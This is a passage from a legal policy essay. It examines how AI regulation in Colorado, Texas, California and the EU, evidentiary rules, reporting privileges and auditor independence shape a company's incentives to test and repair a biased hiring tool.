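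Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required deployers to carry out assessments, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It applies from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

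| | European Union | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the retailer must record | The tool's logs, plus reports of risks and serious incidents | Possible harms, safeguards and the decision to go ahead | Whatever is reasonably necessary to show that it followed the law |
| How long it must keep the record | At least six months for logs | While it uses the tool, or five years if that is longer | At least three years after each decision |
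| Express duty to compare pass rates | No | No | No |
| When the duty applies | December 2027 | Already, for new tools; by the end of 2027 for older ones | January 2027 |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) may still make it riskier for a company not to know about its tool's faults, because rejected applicants who learn that a tool was involved are more likely to suspect it and sue. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can then ask which tool it was, who developed it and what kinds of personal data it used, and can request a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

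The retailer would also learn more from its vendor, because developers must give deployers a written account of a tool's known limitations and risks. The law voids contract terms that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination, and courts must divide fault between them. A retailer that ignored its vendor's written warning could therefore bear a larger share of the fault, which gives it a reason to investigate.

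Colorado's enforcement rules could discourage companies from being candid about mistakes. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, but can skip this step if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to limit that exception to systemic or uncorrected failures. The Chamber wants lighter regulation generally, but this request makes sense. Without the limit, a company could lose its chance to correct an isolated mistake without a penalty because an employee had recorded it.

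The analyst's email is less of a problem under the new Colorado law than it first appears, because the law requires notices, records and human review but does not itself forbid a biased tool. A company can therefore know about the pass rates without knowingly violating the law. Discrimination law still applies, and following the Colorado law is no defence to a discrimination claim.

Critics of required records expect companies to fill in the forms without changing their systems, as Waldman found with privacy assessments. California partly addresses this by requiring an attestation and giving regulators the right to see the full report. These rules make it risky to fabricate an assessment, but a company could still carry out a shallow one and truthfully attest to it.

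### The Texas defence for violations found by testing

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, contains a safe harbour that appears to reward testing directly. A defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through testing, including red-teaming. The clause does not require the company to fix anything. It also sets no deadline for discovery, so a company might argue that it still qualifies if it ran the test after the attorney general contacted it.

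Colorado's abandoned 2024 act had a similar defence, but only for a company that discovered and cured the violation and followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The Texas clause doesn't require a cure. If it covered every kind of liability, the company in the worked example could spend $50,000 on the test, leave the hazard alone and owe nothing more. That would be cheaper than fixing the hazard or not testing. Companies would test more, but the people their systems hurt would be no better off.

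The clause protects companies only from lawsuits that the attorney general brings under the Texas law. Penalties in those lawsuits run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have cured, from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues. Rejected applicants cannot sue under the Texas law, but they can bring federal discrimination claims and could use the test report as evidence.

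The retailer probably doesn't need the defence, because the law forbids companies to deploy AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in pass rates is not enough by itself to prove intent. A company that intends to discriminate would rarely need a test to find that out, although a test might show its head office that a local manager had set up the tool to reject women. The defence could matter more if the retailer reads the analyst's email and keeps using the tool, because a court might then infer that the retailer wanted the result.

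Supporters of the law can point to other provisions that do encourage repairs. The attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the company cures the violation within that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. The state also cannot collect penalties for a system that nobody has deployed, so the retailer could test its tool before launch without risking a Texas fine. A judge might read the testing defence alongside these provisions and expect a repair, so a careful lawyer would advise the client to fix whatever it finds.

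### Protecting the people who report

Aviation and medicine rely on reporting systems that limit how anyone can use a report against the person or organisation that made it. Since 1976, NASA has collected more than two million confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless the incident was a crime or caused an accident.

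Those reports show that people will describe their own mistakes if they trust whoever collects the reports, but it's unclear how many accidents the system prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. A similar system for AI could let the retailer's analyst warn other employers about the vendor's tool without naming the retailer. Today, a lawyer worried about waiver would normally advise against such a warning.

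The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets US hospitals send reports of errors to specialist organisations that analyse them. The Act makes those reports privileged, but not patients' medical records. In 2019 the inspector general of the US health department found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with one of these organisations. Of those hospitals, 80% said the feedback had helped them prevent harm, though this figure reflects their opinion rather than a measured fall in injuries.

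Legal protection doesn't help if staff fail to recognise a hazard. An earlier study by the same inspector general looked at Medicare patients in hospital in 2008, before the new organisations were widely used. Hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed these patients, often because staff did not think the events needed reporting. Likewise, an analyst who doesn't know that a 15-point gap in pass rates could be a legal problem won't report one, however safe reporting is.

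Environmental law offers the closest comparison to an AI deployer testing its own system. In the 1990s more than 20 US states passed laws to encourage companies to audit their own pollution. Some made the audits privileged, and others waived penalties for violations that a company reported and corrected. The federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed the privilege and offered lower penalties instead. Under its policy as revised in 2000, a company can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through regular auditing, discloses it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the law.

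That policy comes close to rewarding the whole sequence of looking, recording and fixing. By October 1999 about 670 organisations had used it to disclose violations at more than 2,700 facilities. But in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Pfaff and Sanchirico compared these cases with ordinary enforcement and found that the disclosed violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. A company may keep quiet about a serious violation because disclosure could still bring lawsuits, expensive repairs and bad publicity.

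Short and Toffel reached a more favourable conclusion in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011). Companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Those companies had volunteered, so they may already have been more willing than others to improve.

The evidence for a privilege that keeps audits secret is weaker. A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no significant difference in how much companies audited between states with and without the privilege. In a 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, more than 90% of the companies that audited said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. If that is typical, companies audit because they fear inspection, and secrecy adds little incentive. AI deployers face far fewer inspectors, so a privilege might affect them more,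 but it would also remove one of the few ways their victims can learn what happened.

Defenders of protected reporting reply that victims lose access only to the report, since they can still get the original records. This is a good answer for a patient, whose medical record may describe the operation, but a weaker one for a rejected applicant, who needs thousands of other people's applications and an expert to analyse them.

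### Repairs that a jury may not hear about

A company might hesitate to fix a hazard after an injury because the repair could look like an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the victim cannot prove that the company was at fault by citing measures it took after the injury that would have made the injury less likely. Schwarcz and colleagues explain that the rule is meant to encourage safety improvements such as repairs and changes to company policies.

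Suppose a rejected applicant sues, and the retailer then lowers its cutoff from 70 to 60. The applicant probably could not use the change as evidence that the old cutoff was unfair. But if the retailer argued that no fairer cutoff was practical, the applicant could use the change to rebut that.

The rule gives less protection to the investigation behind a repair. Federal courts have generally refused to treat a report on what went wrong as a repair, so the jury may hear about the audit that led the retailer to change its cutoff. The rule also does not stop the applicant from obtaining documents in discovery. It encourages a company to fix a fault it already knows about, but does little to encourage looking for faults or writing down what it finds.

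Critics doubt that companies need this encouragement. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court refused to apply the state's version of the rule to a strict liability claim over a defective vehicle. It reasoned that a mass producer would not risk many more injuries and lawsuits by leaving a defect in place merely to avoid having the repair used as evidence against it. That argument is weaker for the retailer, which might expect few further claims if it left the cutoff alone, because rejected applicants seldom sue.

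### Confidentiality without lawyers

Schwarcz and colleagues want to protect investigations of cyberattacks without giving companies a reason to put lawyers in charge. An attack would trigger their proposed privilege, no matter who led the response. The privilege would cover communications among the company's own technical staff, and the company would not lose it by showing a report to an insurer, regulator or business partner. Companies could then commission full written reports and send them to everyone who needed them.

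They would add an evidence rule modelled on Rule 407, because the privilege and the rule would each cover something the other might miss. If a report recommends ten improvements and the company makes six, the privilege would protect the other four recommendations, which an evidence rule about repairs might not. But a court might hold that the privilege does not cover facts, such as the fact that the company now requires a second proof of identity at login. The evidence rule would keep that improvement from counting against the company.

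Schwarcz and colleagues accept that the privilege would deprive victims of evidence of carelessness, so they pair it with compulsory disclosure. A 2022 federal law already requires some operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and finance companies, to report serious attacks to the government, including the weaknesses the attackers exploited and the defences in place. Schwarcz and colleagues suggest extending that duty to every severe attack. They acknowledge that a company would still choose what information to collect, so nobody could obtain an analysis it never ran.

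Their more ambitious proposal would legally require companies to preserve server logs, copies of disks and other digital evidence, and to hand them to plaintiffs in discovery. Software could turn some of this material into standard reports for lawyers and regulators who lack technical expertise. Victims would no longer depend on the company's own investigation to prove their case, so the company could speak frankly in it.

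The retailer's equivalent evidence would be the applications, the tool's scores, each cutoff and the final decisions. If the retailer had to preserve these records and give them to an applicant's expert, it could safely let its engineers read the analyst's findings.

It is less clear when such a privilege should begin for a hiring tool, because its failures seldom happen on a specific date. Schwarcz and colleagues excluded work done before a cyberattack from their proposed privilege because their interviews suggested that most companies tested their security even without privilege. They also feared that a wider privilege, like those earlier reformers had proposed, would let companies hide routine records by passing them through consultants.

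Nobody has shown that AI deployers are as willing to test. Many employers in New York did not publish a bias audit, even though a law required covered employers to do so. Companies can already keep some bias tests secret by putting lawyers in charge, as Workday did. If a privilege began only after a complaint, companies would still have that reason to put lawyers in charge of tests before launch, when repairs are cheapest. No legislature has tried the full package, so the case for it rests on interviews about how lawyers behave under the present rules.

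### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. The plant normally chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. Half the plants kept the usual arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements as a check, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

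Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. Independent checks found that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant was within the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

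Because the researchers chose plants at random, the new rules must have caused the improvement. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, since the plants got nearly all of them together. Gujarat also had a fixed legal limit and a regulator able to close plants, so an honest reading above the limit could lead to closure. New York's bias audit law sets no minimum ratio and offers no safe harbour to an employer that publishes a bad result, and the employer hires the auditor. Assigning auditors at random there might make audits more accurate without making employers repair their tools.

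*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes related proposals for the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. It proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties, standardising contracts so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and imposing a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry jobs. It calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. It also proposes safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, provided that victims of real failures can still recover compensation.

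Under one proposal, the public might see a redacted report while directors, executives and sometimes regulators see the full one. That is better for safety than a privileged report that stays with the lawyers, but the public would have to trust that the company removed only what it had to.

Two developers have given evaluators more freedom to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently on an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information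 and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's terms give broader access than OpenAI's, but they cover only one evaluator, METR, while OpenAI's cover four. Under either arrangement, an outsider can't easily tell whether a redacted passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing result. Some redaction is reasonable, because an evaluator who sees security weaknesses should not publish instructions for exploiting them. Readers could judge the redactions better if each report stated how many there were and the reason for each. Both companies adopted these terms voluntarily, which shows that a developer can agree to them but not that a typical deployer would.

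The government is also pressing developers to hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire one by 31 December. The deadline implements a voluntary accord that the White House announced in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, a month after the hiring deadline. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that produced false readings in Gujarat.

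California enacted two laws in September that could make auditors more independent. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office says one sets up a voluntary system in which expert organisations assess AI systems and models. CIO Dive reports that the other creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to Pillsbury, a 2025 draft of the first law would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injuries and property damage unless they had committed intentional misconduct. Such a defence rewards developers for being certified, so its effect on safety would depend on how hard certification was to get.

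Even an honest outside review can leave a company worse off in court. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that a review may help establish negligence if it shows that the company knew of potential harms and did not respond appropriately. They list this as one reason employees might withhold information from a reviewer or alter it. Their paper concerns companies that develop advanced AI, but the retailer's staff could have the same fear if a reviewer asked about the hiring tool.

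The warning applies to companies that fail to respond, so the retailer could reduce the risk by repairing the tool and recording the repair. Homewood and colleagues also recommend that companies check for problems and resolve them before the reviewer arrives. They include law firms among the possible reviewers, partly because privilege can protect a law firm's findings. But privilege could again keep those findings from the retailer's engineers.
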